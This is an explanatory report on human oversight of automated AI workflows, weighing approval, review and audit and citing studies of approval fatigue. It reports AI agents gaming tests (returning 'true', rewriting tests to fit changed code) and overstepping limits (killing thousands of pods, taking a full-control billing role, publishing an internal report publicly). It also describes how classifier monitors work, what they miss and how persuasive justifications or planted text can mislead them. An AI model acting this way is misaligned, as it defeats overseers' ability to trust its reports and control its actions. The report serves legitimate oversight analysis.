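# Human oversight of fully orchestrated AI workflows: what people are still needed for

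## What a fully orchestrated workflow is and where a person can stand in it

A fully orchestrated AI workflow is a process that starts by itself, divides work among AI agents, checks what they produce and acts on the result, without needing a person to take part in any run. Here, an agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that its output can edit a file, send a letter or start another agent. Many of the documented examples come from software companies. On 2 June 2026 GitHub, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, announced in *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* that its coding agent could now run on a schedule or in response to events. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, a person now defines a task once instead of giving it to the agent each time.

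Such a process still involves people. Someone wrote the task, someone may be watching a dashboard, and someone owns the company. The dispute over human oversight is about which of these people are still needed, and for what. The usual answer, "keep a human in the loop", covers several different jobs.

### One run, from trigger to effect

An imaginary company runs a software pipeline overnight. A customer reports that the export button produces an empty file for any account with more than 10,000 rows. The report's arrival is the trigger, the event that starts a run. An orchestrator, the program or agent that splits up a task and decides what happens next, looks for duplicates of the report, then tells one agent to find the cause and another to write a fix. The fix goes to the checkers: a set of automated tests, a fixed rule that rejects any change to the payments code, and another agent that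 reads the new code for mistakes. The workflow then reaches a gate, a point where it stops until a person or a checker lets it continue. This gate opens when every checker has passed the fix. The workflow then merges the fix into the main code and deploys it to customers, and a log records each step.

Most of this exists already. Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma's *Build agents that run automatically* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, handles its own bug reports. A report in a chat channel starts an agent that checks for duplicates, investigates the cause, attempts a fix and replies with a summary. A separate automation grades each proposed change by risk. It approves the low-risk ones itself, assigns up to two human reviewers to the others, and logs its decisions so that staff can audit them.

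*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) distinguishes orchestrators that follow fixed rules from those that are themselves language models, which handle unforeseen situations better but make less predictable mistakes. The paper's gate can let an action through, block it, alter it first (by removing confidential data, for example), or escalate it to a person. Escalation can happen because a rule written in advance requires it, because an agent reports uncertainty and requests help, or because the orchestrator detects something unusual, such as mounting costs. People fully control only the first of these triggers. In the other two cases, whether anyone learns of the problem depends on the workflow's own judgement.

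A human-review checkpoint in a workflow diagram doesn't show that a person reviews anything, because a script can give the approval instead. When Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype, its supply-chain scenario reached a human-review checkpoint an average of 9.3 times per run, and a script approved every time so that the runs could finish unattended. This was a reasonable way to test the system, and the log recorded the approvals as scripted.

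Now suppose the overnight pipeline deploys 600 changes a day. At ten minutes each, full human review would take 100 person-hours a day, which is full-time work for twelve or thirteen people. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports a much lower volume at Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, where merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, cites a much higher figure of over 30,000 changes a day for the AI company Anthropic. Ten minutes is also a short time for a review. Manji, the technical lead of a London startup, describes a fairly typical agent-assisted change there with 922 changed lines. To review it in ten minutes, a person would have to read about three lines every two seconds.

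*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that meaningful oversight takes the same time and expertise that automation was supposed to free up. This is a strong argument against having a person examine everything, but a weaker one against putting a person elsewhere in the process.

The second example is a lender whose workflow refuses loan applications. An application arrives, agents collect bank records and estimate the risk, a checker compares the result with the lender's rules, and a refusal goes out. The structure is the same, but the outcome affects someone who neither set up the workflow nor runs it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) place such people outside the system and argue that they need their own channels for learning what happened, contesting it and getting a remedy. Errors are also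 harder to notice and undo. A bad software fix tends to produce complaints, and engineers can often reverse it the next morning. A wrongly refused applicant may have lost the house by then, and the lender never finds out that this applicant would have repaid.

### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux (2026) give the clearest definitions in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, based on what would happen if the person did nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

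Two very similar screens can put an engineer either in the loop or on the loop. One asks "merge this fix?" and waits for an answer, while the other announces that the fix will merge in fifteen minutes unless somebody objects. If nobody responds, only the second pipeline merges the fix. Which arrangement suits a task depends partly on speed. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may decide too slowly.

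A person can be on the loop in several ways. An engineer may watch the pipeline live and stop a fix before it ships. She may instead read the log on Monday and change how the pipeline behaves from then on, though last week's fixes have already reached customers. Or she may set limits beforehand, such as the rule that protects the payments code. Baum and Laux count all three as on the loop because the workflow runs without her in each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate results, and notes that this approach scales but reveals harm to individuals late. This is a serious problem for the lender, because a quarterly chart of refusals can look normal even when one applicant's file contains somebody else's debts.

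Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which process is meant, so the claim is incomplete unless it names the process. Suppose a manager presses a button each morning that releases the night's 600 fixes together. She is in the loop for the release, but her only decision about any particular fix was to let it go out with the rest. The same ambiguity arises at the lender if a clerk signs every refusal but relies on a machine-made credit score that nobody examined. Baum and Laux point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

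A person can be in the loop without overseeing the process. A clerk who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without looking, is a necessary part of the process. Baum and Laux don't consider that clerk an overseer, because an overseer must be prepared and positioned to notice problems and intervene.

Some of the confusion comes from the history of the term "human in the loop", which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace to three separate fields. In aviation, the person is meant to prevent harm. In weapons policy, the person is meant to authorise action, and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) applies the term to machines that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. In machine learning, the person mostly provides feedback for training. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) counts anyone who marks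 an email as spam as a human in the loop, although that person prevents very little harm and authorises nothing.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say they would prefer to drop the loop metaphor. A remotely operated robot has a real loop, they argue, because information comes back from its sensors and instructions return to its motors, whereas a decision system has no such return path. They also object that learning loops were never meant to provide oversight, and that loose talk of loops lets companies make a system sound safer than it is. They are right about the metaphor, but Baum and Laux's distinction still holds because one can test whether a run halts when the person is absent.

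### Approval, review and audit

People in the same position in a workflow can do different things. Three activities often go by the same name, but they differ in what the person sees, when they see it, and what they can change.

| | What the person sees | When | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A proposed action, perhaps only a summary of it | Before it takes effect | Whether it goes ahead |
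| Review | The work itself, and a standard to judge it by | Before it takes effect | The work, by correcting it, returning it or rejecting it |
| Audit | A selection of finished work, with the log | After it has taken effect | Future runs, and past results where someone can still undo them |

Approval is the weakest of these, because it counts whether or not anyone examined the work. From 3 October 2026, for example, Manji's startup required every change to its main code to have an approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, 263 changes had met that rule, excluding routine updates by bots. In 71 of them (27 percent), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Some of those approvals passed on Manji's decision, while for others Manji had left the decision to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which, and on GitHub they all look like ordinary approvals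 by the technical lead. An auditor could establish which account approved each change and when, but not who made the decision.

The word "review" is also ambiguous. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning and has clear criteria for doing so. Heavy workloads tend to turn substantive review into ceremonial sign-off, partly through approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve many mostly harmless actions. The reviewer may also be an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined proposed code changes that agents had written. Of those with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 57.63 percent, humans alone had reviewed 8.08 percent, and a mix of both had reviewed the rest.

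The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what the workflow displays. Zhu and Cai observe that a reviewer who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, and that one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Timing is a stricter limit. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, they write, "the interaction is notification rather than control."

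Auditing gives up that chance to stop an error in exchange for a workload people can manage. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors reviewed records of students' conversations with an AI system, predicts that delayed oversight of this kind will become increasingly common for that reason. An audit of 5 percent of the overnight pipeline's changes would cover 30 a day and take five hours. If 1 percent of all changes are faulty, 42 faulty changes ship each week, and even an auditor who never misses a fault will find only about two of them. Over time, the audits give a fair estimate of how often the pipeline fails, but they do almost nothing for the customers who received the other 40 faulty changes. A lender that relied on a 5 percent sample would likewise miss most of the applicants it wrongly refused.

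### Three questions in one

"Is a human still needed?" combines at least three questions that people often argue about as if they were one: who catches errors, who decides what counts as a good result, and who is accountable for what happens.

Practitioners have begun to separate these. Vercel, a web-hosting company, now lets an agent merge most changes to its largest codebase without human review. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, it divides the old review process into "alignment", which means agreeing on what to build and how, and "verification", which means confirming that it works. Vercel justifies dropping the reviewer by arguing that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification. This argument leaves alignment unchanged. Zhu and Cai, writing about robots and automated laboratories, likewise want reports to state separately who chooses the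 goal, how success is measured and who bears responsibility.

Deciding what a workflow should do is a different job from checking its work. Even if the overnight pipeline's checkers were flawless and every fix did exactly what its specification required, there would still be more than one correct way to repair the empty export file. An agent could make large exports work slowly, or it could cap them at 10,000 rows and display a polite message. Either repair could pass every test if the specification called for it, so someone has to decide which one customers should get. Similarly, a lender that could predict perfectly who will default would still have to decide how many defaults to accept in order to lend to people with short credit histories. The committee that sets that policy might be very bad at spotting a misread bank statement.

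Answerability is another separate function. GitHub attributes the code an automation writes to the user who created the automation, and bars that user from approving it. A named engineer is therefore answerable for a change that an agent wrote and the engineer may never have seen. This gives a customer or a manager somebody to go to, and may give the engineer a reason to set the automation up carefully, but it doesn't itself catch errors. Even if the lender's workflow made no mistake, the refused applicant can still reasonably want reasons from somebody with the power to reverse the decision.

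The three questions also call for different evidence. Whether people catch errors that checkers miss can be measured, and the answer may change with the next model. Measurement cannot settle what should count as an error, because counting errors already requires a standard. Who should answer for a harm is a question for ethics and law, whatever the error rate. If an experiment found that human reviewers caught nothing the checkers had missed, the company with the overnight pipeline would have good grounds to stop paying for 100 hours of reading a day. It would still need someone to choose between the two repairs to the export button and someone to whom the customer could complain.

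## How workflows check their own work without human review

Several software teams no longer have people review every change. The best documented is a small group at OpenAI that started a product from an empty code repository in August 2025 and let no one write code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the product had about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and roughly 1,500 merged changes. Three engineers directed the agents at first, averaging 3.5 changes per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. The engineers could review changes before they were merged but didn't have to, and over time they handed almost all the reviewing to other agents.

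Whether that was sensible depends on what the agents' checks can establish. The documented checks are of four kinds: fixed rules and tests, tests hidden from the agent that writes the code, judgements by AI models, and real-world outcomes.

### The life of one change at OpenAI

An engineer describes a task and starts an agent. The agent writes the change, launches its own copy of the application, clicks through it in a browser, and reads the logs to check whether the change works. It then reviews its own code and asks other agents to review it. It answers their comments and revises the code until they all approve it, and it often merges the result itself. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep. The agent calls a person only when it decides that a task needs judgement.

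In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo recalls that the writing agent at first gave in to every comment, and some changes never settled. The team therefore told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and to raise only fairly serious problems, and it let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. Unanimous approval from reviewers told to be lenient is weaker evidence than it sounds. Such leniency may suit an internal desktop application, where a bad merge is easy to reverse, but at the lender it would let doubtful refusals through.

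Lopopolo says the team's output rose further, from about 3.5 changes per engineer per day at the end of December to between five and ten in January, after OpenAI released a stronger model. The team then built Symphony, an orchestrator that gives every open task on a project board its own agent. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that some OpenAI teams merged six times as many changes in the first three weeks. By June, Lopopolo's team had reached 70 changes per engineer per week, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026). Tessl gives the starting point as 3.5 per week, which would make the increase twentyfold, but OpenAI's own account gives 3.5 per day, or 17.5 per five-day week, which makes it about fourfold.

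In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Lopopolo told Aakash that he couldn't possibly look at all the code changes, and that he couldn't before their number increased either. People now do most of their reading after the code is merged. Lopopolo's reading works as an audit, because he treats it as a sample that shows where the agents are struggling. People are on the loop for individual changes, which they monitor without approving each one. They remain in the loop at one point, because somebody must approve a basic test of the whole application before each release.

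### Rules and tests the agent can see

The team's simplest checkers are programs that look for forbidden patterns in the code. For example, the application is divided into layers, and code in one layer may depend on other layers in only one direction. A program rejects any change that breaks this rule, and its error message explains how to fix it.

Many such rules begin as a person's complaint. Lopopolo (2026), in *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*, aims never to give the same review comment twice. One example is the timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply over a network. Many engineers have dealt with outages caused by a missing timeout. After fixing such an outage, an engineer can have an agent write a rule that rejects every future network call without a timeout.

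A fixed rule gives the same result every time, whatever an agent argues, but it establishes very little. A rule that only requires a timeout to exist, for example, will accept one of ten hours.

Tests go further, because they run the code on an example and compare the result with the expected one. But they show only that the code works on those examples, and an agent told to make the tests pass may write code that does nothing else. This happened at StrongDM, a company whose software helps manage who can use which online services. McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents soon took shortcuts such as "return true", a line that makes a piece of code give the result "true" for any input. For example, if the code has to decide whether an employee may open a file, and every test involves an employee who may, then code that lets everyone open the file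 will pass.

Writing more tests helps, but the agent may be able to edit them too. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) warns of agents that change how a program behaves and then "fix" the test to match. He advises people to read test changes more carefully than code changes, which doesn't help teams that have decided to read neither.

### Tests the agent cannot see

One of StrongDM's rules was "Code must not be reviewed by humans", so the team needed a check that didn't rely on people and that agents couldn't game. It used scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase. Agents can't tailor their code to scenarios they haven't seen. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who had visited the team, compares this to hiring outside testers. McCarthy compares it to machine learning, where researchers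 hold back some data during training and test the model on it afterwards.

StrongDM's software works with services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, which limit how often a program may call them. To run the scenarios without these limits, the team had agents build working imitations of six services. It could then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to test on the real services.

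Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, which is the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the team ran 200 scenarios 50 times each and 9,700 of the 10,000 runs met that standard, satisfaction would be 97 percent.

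An average of this kind can hide a serious fault. The 300 bad runs might be scattered, with one or two in most scenarios, or they might be every run of six scenarios, one of which is removing the access of an employee who has just been dismissed. Satisfaction is 97 percent either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires either a person who looks at the separate scenarios or a rule that sets a minimum for each.

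Hidden tests can show that code works beyond the examples its author had, but they don't cover situations that nobody put into a scenario, and they become less useful each time a failure goes back to the agent as a hint. The imitation services are another weak point. If the agents misread how Slack handles a deleted account, they may build the same mistake into both the product and the imitation, and the test will pass. Willison reports that StrongDM required its imitations to work with widely used public software, written for the real services and not by StrongDM's own agents, which gave partial protection against such shared mistakes.

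McCarthy doesn't report satisfaction scores or how many faults reached customers. His account is good evidence that visible tests can fail and that a small team can build the alternative, but much weaker evidence that the resulting software is safe to use without anyone reading the code.

### Judgements by other models

At StrongDM, a language model decides whether a run would "probably satisfy the user". Models can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an action goes beyond what a person asked for. They can also be wrong, or accept a plausible but bad justification for an action.

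Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks for a person's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that gives most of these approvals to a model. Actions that only read information go ahead immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, because people can inspect and undo those edits later. Commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

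The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, which would make long tasks frustrating. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

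Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, since an agent might produce a persuasive reason why the user had "implicitly" agreed. Anthropic also removes the text that the agent has read in files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A separate filter scans that text and warns the agent if anything looks hostile. The classifier did worse when Anthropic gave it the explanations and the text. Without this information, though, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or made it up.

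When an orchestrator delegates a task, the subordinate agent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. The classifier runs again when the work comes back, in case hostile text has taken over the subordinate agent along the way, but this second check can only attach a warning to the results.

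The 0.4 percent figure, from March 2026, comes from 10,000 real actions by Claude Code when used by Anthropic's staff. The 17 percent figure comes from 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may be better or worse at catching that kind.

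In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems, though human approvers may not always be careful.

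After a block in Claude Code, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, stop the session and bring in a person. If nobody is available to ask, the process ends. OpenAI has a similar system, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within preset limits. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The working agent found a safer route in four of the refused cases, so only three stopped for a person instead of 720. These numbers measure how rarely the system interrupts anyone, not whether the 713 approvals were right.

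Anthropic also uses a model to review finished code. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company checked past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Very good engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. The reviewer may catch a larger share of bugs overall, because the ones that cause incidents are probably harder to spot than most.

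Osmani adds that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The two figures suggest that the reviewer's warnings are well worth acting on, but that a review with no warnings is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

### What happens after release

Anthropic could run that retrospective review only because the incidents had already happened. Crashes and complaints are also checks, and they can expose requirements that nobody thought to write down. Osmani argues that model reviewers are poor at finding such requirements because they examine the existing code and rarely notice what is missing from the request. If the overnight pipeline's customers need their exported files to open in an old accounting program, and no test or specification mentions this, the company will probably learn of it from a customer complaint.

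The drawback is that the customer suffers the fault first. Lopopolo's team accepts this trade. It has few checks that can hold up a merge, and it often reruns unreliable tests later, on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes slowly. But the harm a mistake does matters at least as much as the team's speed, and working faster wouldn't make the lender's wrong refusals any easier to correct.

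Incident rates also depend on whether they are measured per change or per month. At Honeycomb, where merges on the busiest weekdays more than doubled, incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. Each change was therefore about as safe as before. That is a respectable result for code that is now mostly AI-written, but customers still have more outages per month.

Some errors, such as wrongly refusing a loan, produce no outcome that the workflow can observe. If a lender's workflow learned only from loans that borrowers failed to repay, it would become steadily more reluctant to lend.

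### Does every checker need a checker?

Willison says the most consequential question in software development is how anyone can prove that a program works if agents write both the program and its tests. Behind this question is an old regress argument. A workflow's output deserves trust only if a reliable checker has passed it, but showing that the checker is reliable requires a second checker, and the second needs a third. The chain either never ends, loops back so that the agents vouch for one another, or stops at something nobody has checked. People who make this argument usually conclude that a human has to be the final checker.

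Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so anyone who doubts Claude's work has some reason to doubt those judgments too, especially if the judging model shares Claude Code's blind spots.

If the need for another checker ruled out trusting a model, it would also rule out trusting the person at the end of the chain, because human reviewers make mistakes too. Human engineers had missed every bug in Anthropic's retrospective review.

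A chain of checkers can end in something that isn't a checker, either a specification or an observed outcome. For example, once someone has specified that a network call must have a timeout, a small program can check whether it has one. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) would let agents run unattended only where the check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, as this one is. An observed outcome can be a user's correction. Anthropic's judge was supposed to count a session as a success only if the user hadn't needed to correct the agent, and someone can look up corrections in the log. The auto mode classifier is likewise checked against 52 actions that real people had refused or flagged.

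That reply removes the need for a person to inspect each result, but somebody still has to supply the specification and decide which outcomes count as failures. In the cases documented so far, people did both. At OpenAI, people turn users' feedback into criteria that a change must meet. One of the team's tests rejects any text with straight quotation marks because they annoyed the designer. Straight quotation marks would never have caused a crash, so they counted as an error only because the designer decided they did.

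An Anthropic research project shows how far agents can get when people give them a good standard for judging their work. The task was to find out whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result then failed to carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys. It took somebody who knew the purpose behind the score to see that plenty of work remained even though the score was nearly perfect.

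Agents can write specifications too. In Tessl's account of how Lopopolo's team produced the specification for Symphony, one agent wrote it from the existing code, a second rebuilt the system from the specification alone, and a third compared the two versions and proposed corrections. People wrote very little of it, but the process still depended on their judgment because it started from a system the team had used and accepted. Symphony's agents also file new tasks when they notice something worth improving, and people decide whether to schedule them. If a company also gave up that decision, the workflow would set its own goals, and the people running it would have no independent standard for judging the result.

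### What the teams say they do not know

Lopopolo says his team doesn't know how well the structure of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over years. One risk is that agents copy whatever patterns they find in the code, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results by hand. When that became too much, the engineers wrote down their principles and set up agents to search the code regularly for departures from them. These agents propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

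This should work for kinds of decay that engineers already recognise. Slow damage of an unfamiliar kind is harder to catch, because the effects of a poor design may take months or years to appear and no quick test measures them. Osmani reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of the company HumanLayer, ran an automated code factory for about four months during which nobody read the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to track down. This is a single secondhand account, and newer models might have coped better. OpenAI's five-month trial went well, but it used a new codebase that the team had designed around its agents, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that others would get the same result without a similar investment. Both trials were too short to show what happens over several years.

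The teams are also unsure how much of their own systems they still understand. A colleague of Lopopolo's once replaced the tool the agents used to control the application, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. His team of seven meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to update one another on the current state of the product. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that when they handed whole tasks to Symphony, they could no longer correct an agent halfway through, and agents sometimes returned work that missed the point entirely. They still work directly with an agent on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgement.

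A second OpenAI team built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), which reports a talk by the engineer Brian Yang, the team used several layers of tests and ran its agents in restricted environments. The agents still wrote sloppy code and took unsafe actions, and Yang advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

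## What human approval catches and what it misses

The older safeguard, which many coding agents still offer, is a human gate, where the agent stops before a risky action and a person approves or rejects it. The argument for it has four premises.

1. Some of the actions that agents propose are dangerous.
2. The person at the gate will notice which ones.
3. A refusal will stop them.
4. The harm avoided is worth the delay.

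If any of these is false, the gate mostly costs time.

### Dangerous actions happen, but rarely

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases among the company's own staff in which the auto mode classifier stopped an agent. One agent tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (the units in which a data centre runs software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another needed read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full control of the account. A third couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

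Most approval prompts ask about routine commands, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many are dangerous, partly because people may disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions in three roles. It labelled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as a cautious one. Human reviewers might agree with each other more often than these roles did, or less often.

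### Whether the person notices

Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. The company therefore had an interest in the result, although an outside research vendor supplied the testers and recorded their answers.

The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

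Approval fatigue, the usual explanation, can't account for most of the failure. Testers early in a session had little reason to be tired, yet they approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were at the start, testers would have caught about 17 percent overall instead of 13.6. The fall from 17 to 5 percent does fit fatigue, but it is a slightly uncertain measure of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers all along.

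Another cause must have been present from the beginning, and it may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues list it alongside anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt encourages both, because the agent has already chosen the action and the person only has to approve it.

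The approval prompt itself may also be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an alert reviewer can't see from the command.

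The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk may well look harder, so the 13.6 percent figure could be too low for real work.

### What developers do with their own code

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that oversight is failing. Users' settings are more revealing, because they show that many people have removed the approval step altogether. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some shell commands through, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost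 anything.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, however, so they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous, so this rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger. It may reflect the kind of question they are asked, since a developer usually knows whether a plan is what she wants but may have no idea what a line of shell code will delete.

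Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live production database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

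The sessions were not randomly assigned, and developers may keep manual approval on when they are working on something fragile, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4 percent would be too low. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, though it counts slightly against the hope that having a stake in the code makes manual approval reliable.

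*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among the less careful reviewers, the figure was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

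Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be just because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more prompts. The figures are self-reported and probably understate how often people approve without close review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the check when they were short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone has come to trust the agent.

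### People do better when danger is common

Other experiments found much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions.

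Some of that overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The larger difference from Anthropic's study is probably that participants only had to judge requests, and more than a third of those requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were writing software when a single bad command appeared, which is much closer to how an engineer would encounter one at work.

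The design of the approval screen also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that could look harmless on their own. In one, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

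| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

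Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Assembling the facts seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, that additional improvement could be chance. Assembling them made no difference when the danger ran through several intermediate files. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the two fuller screens.

The best screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but it also doubled the time per decision and blocked a few more harmless requests. How much of the gain would remain in ordinary work is unknown. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, but their volunteers saw violations in half of the requests.

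### Whether a refusal stops the action

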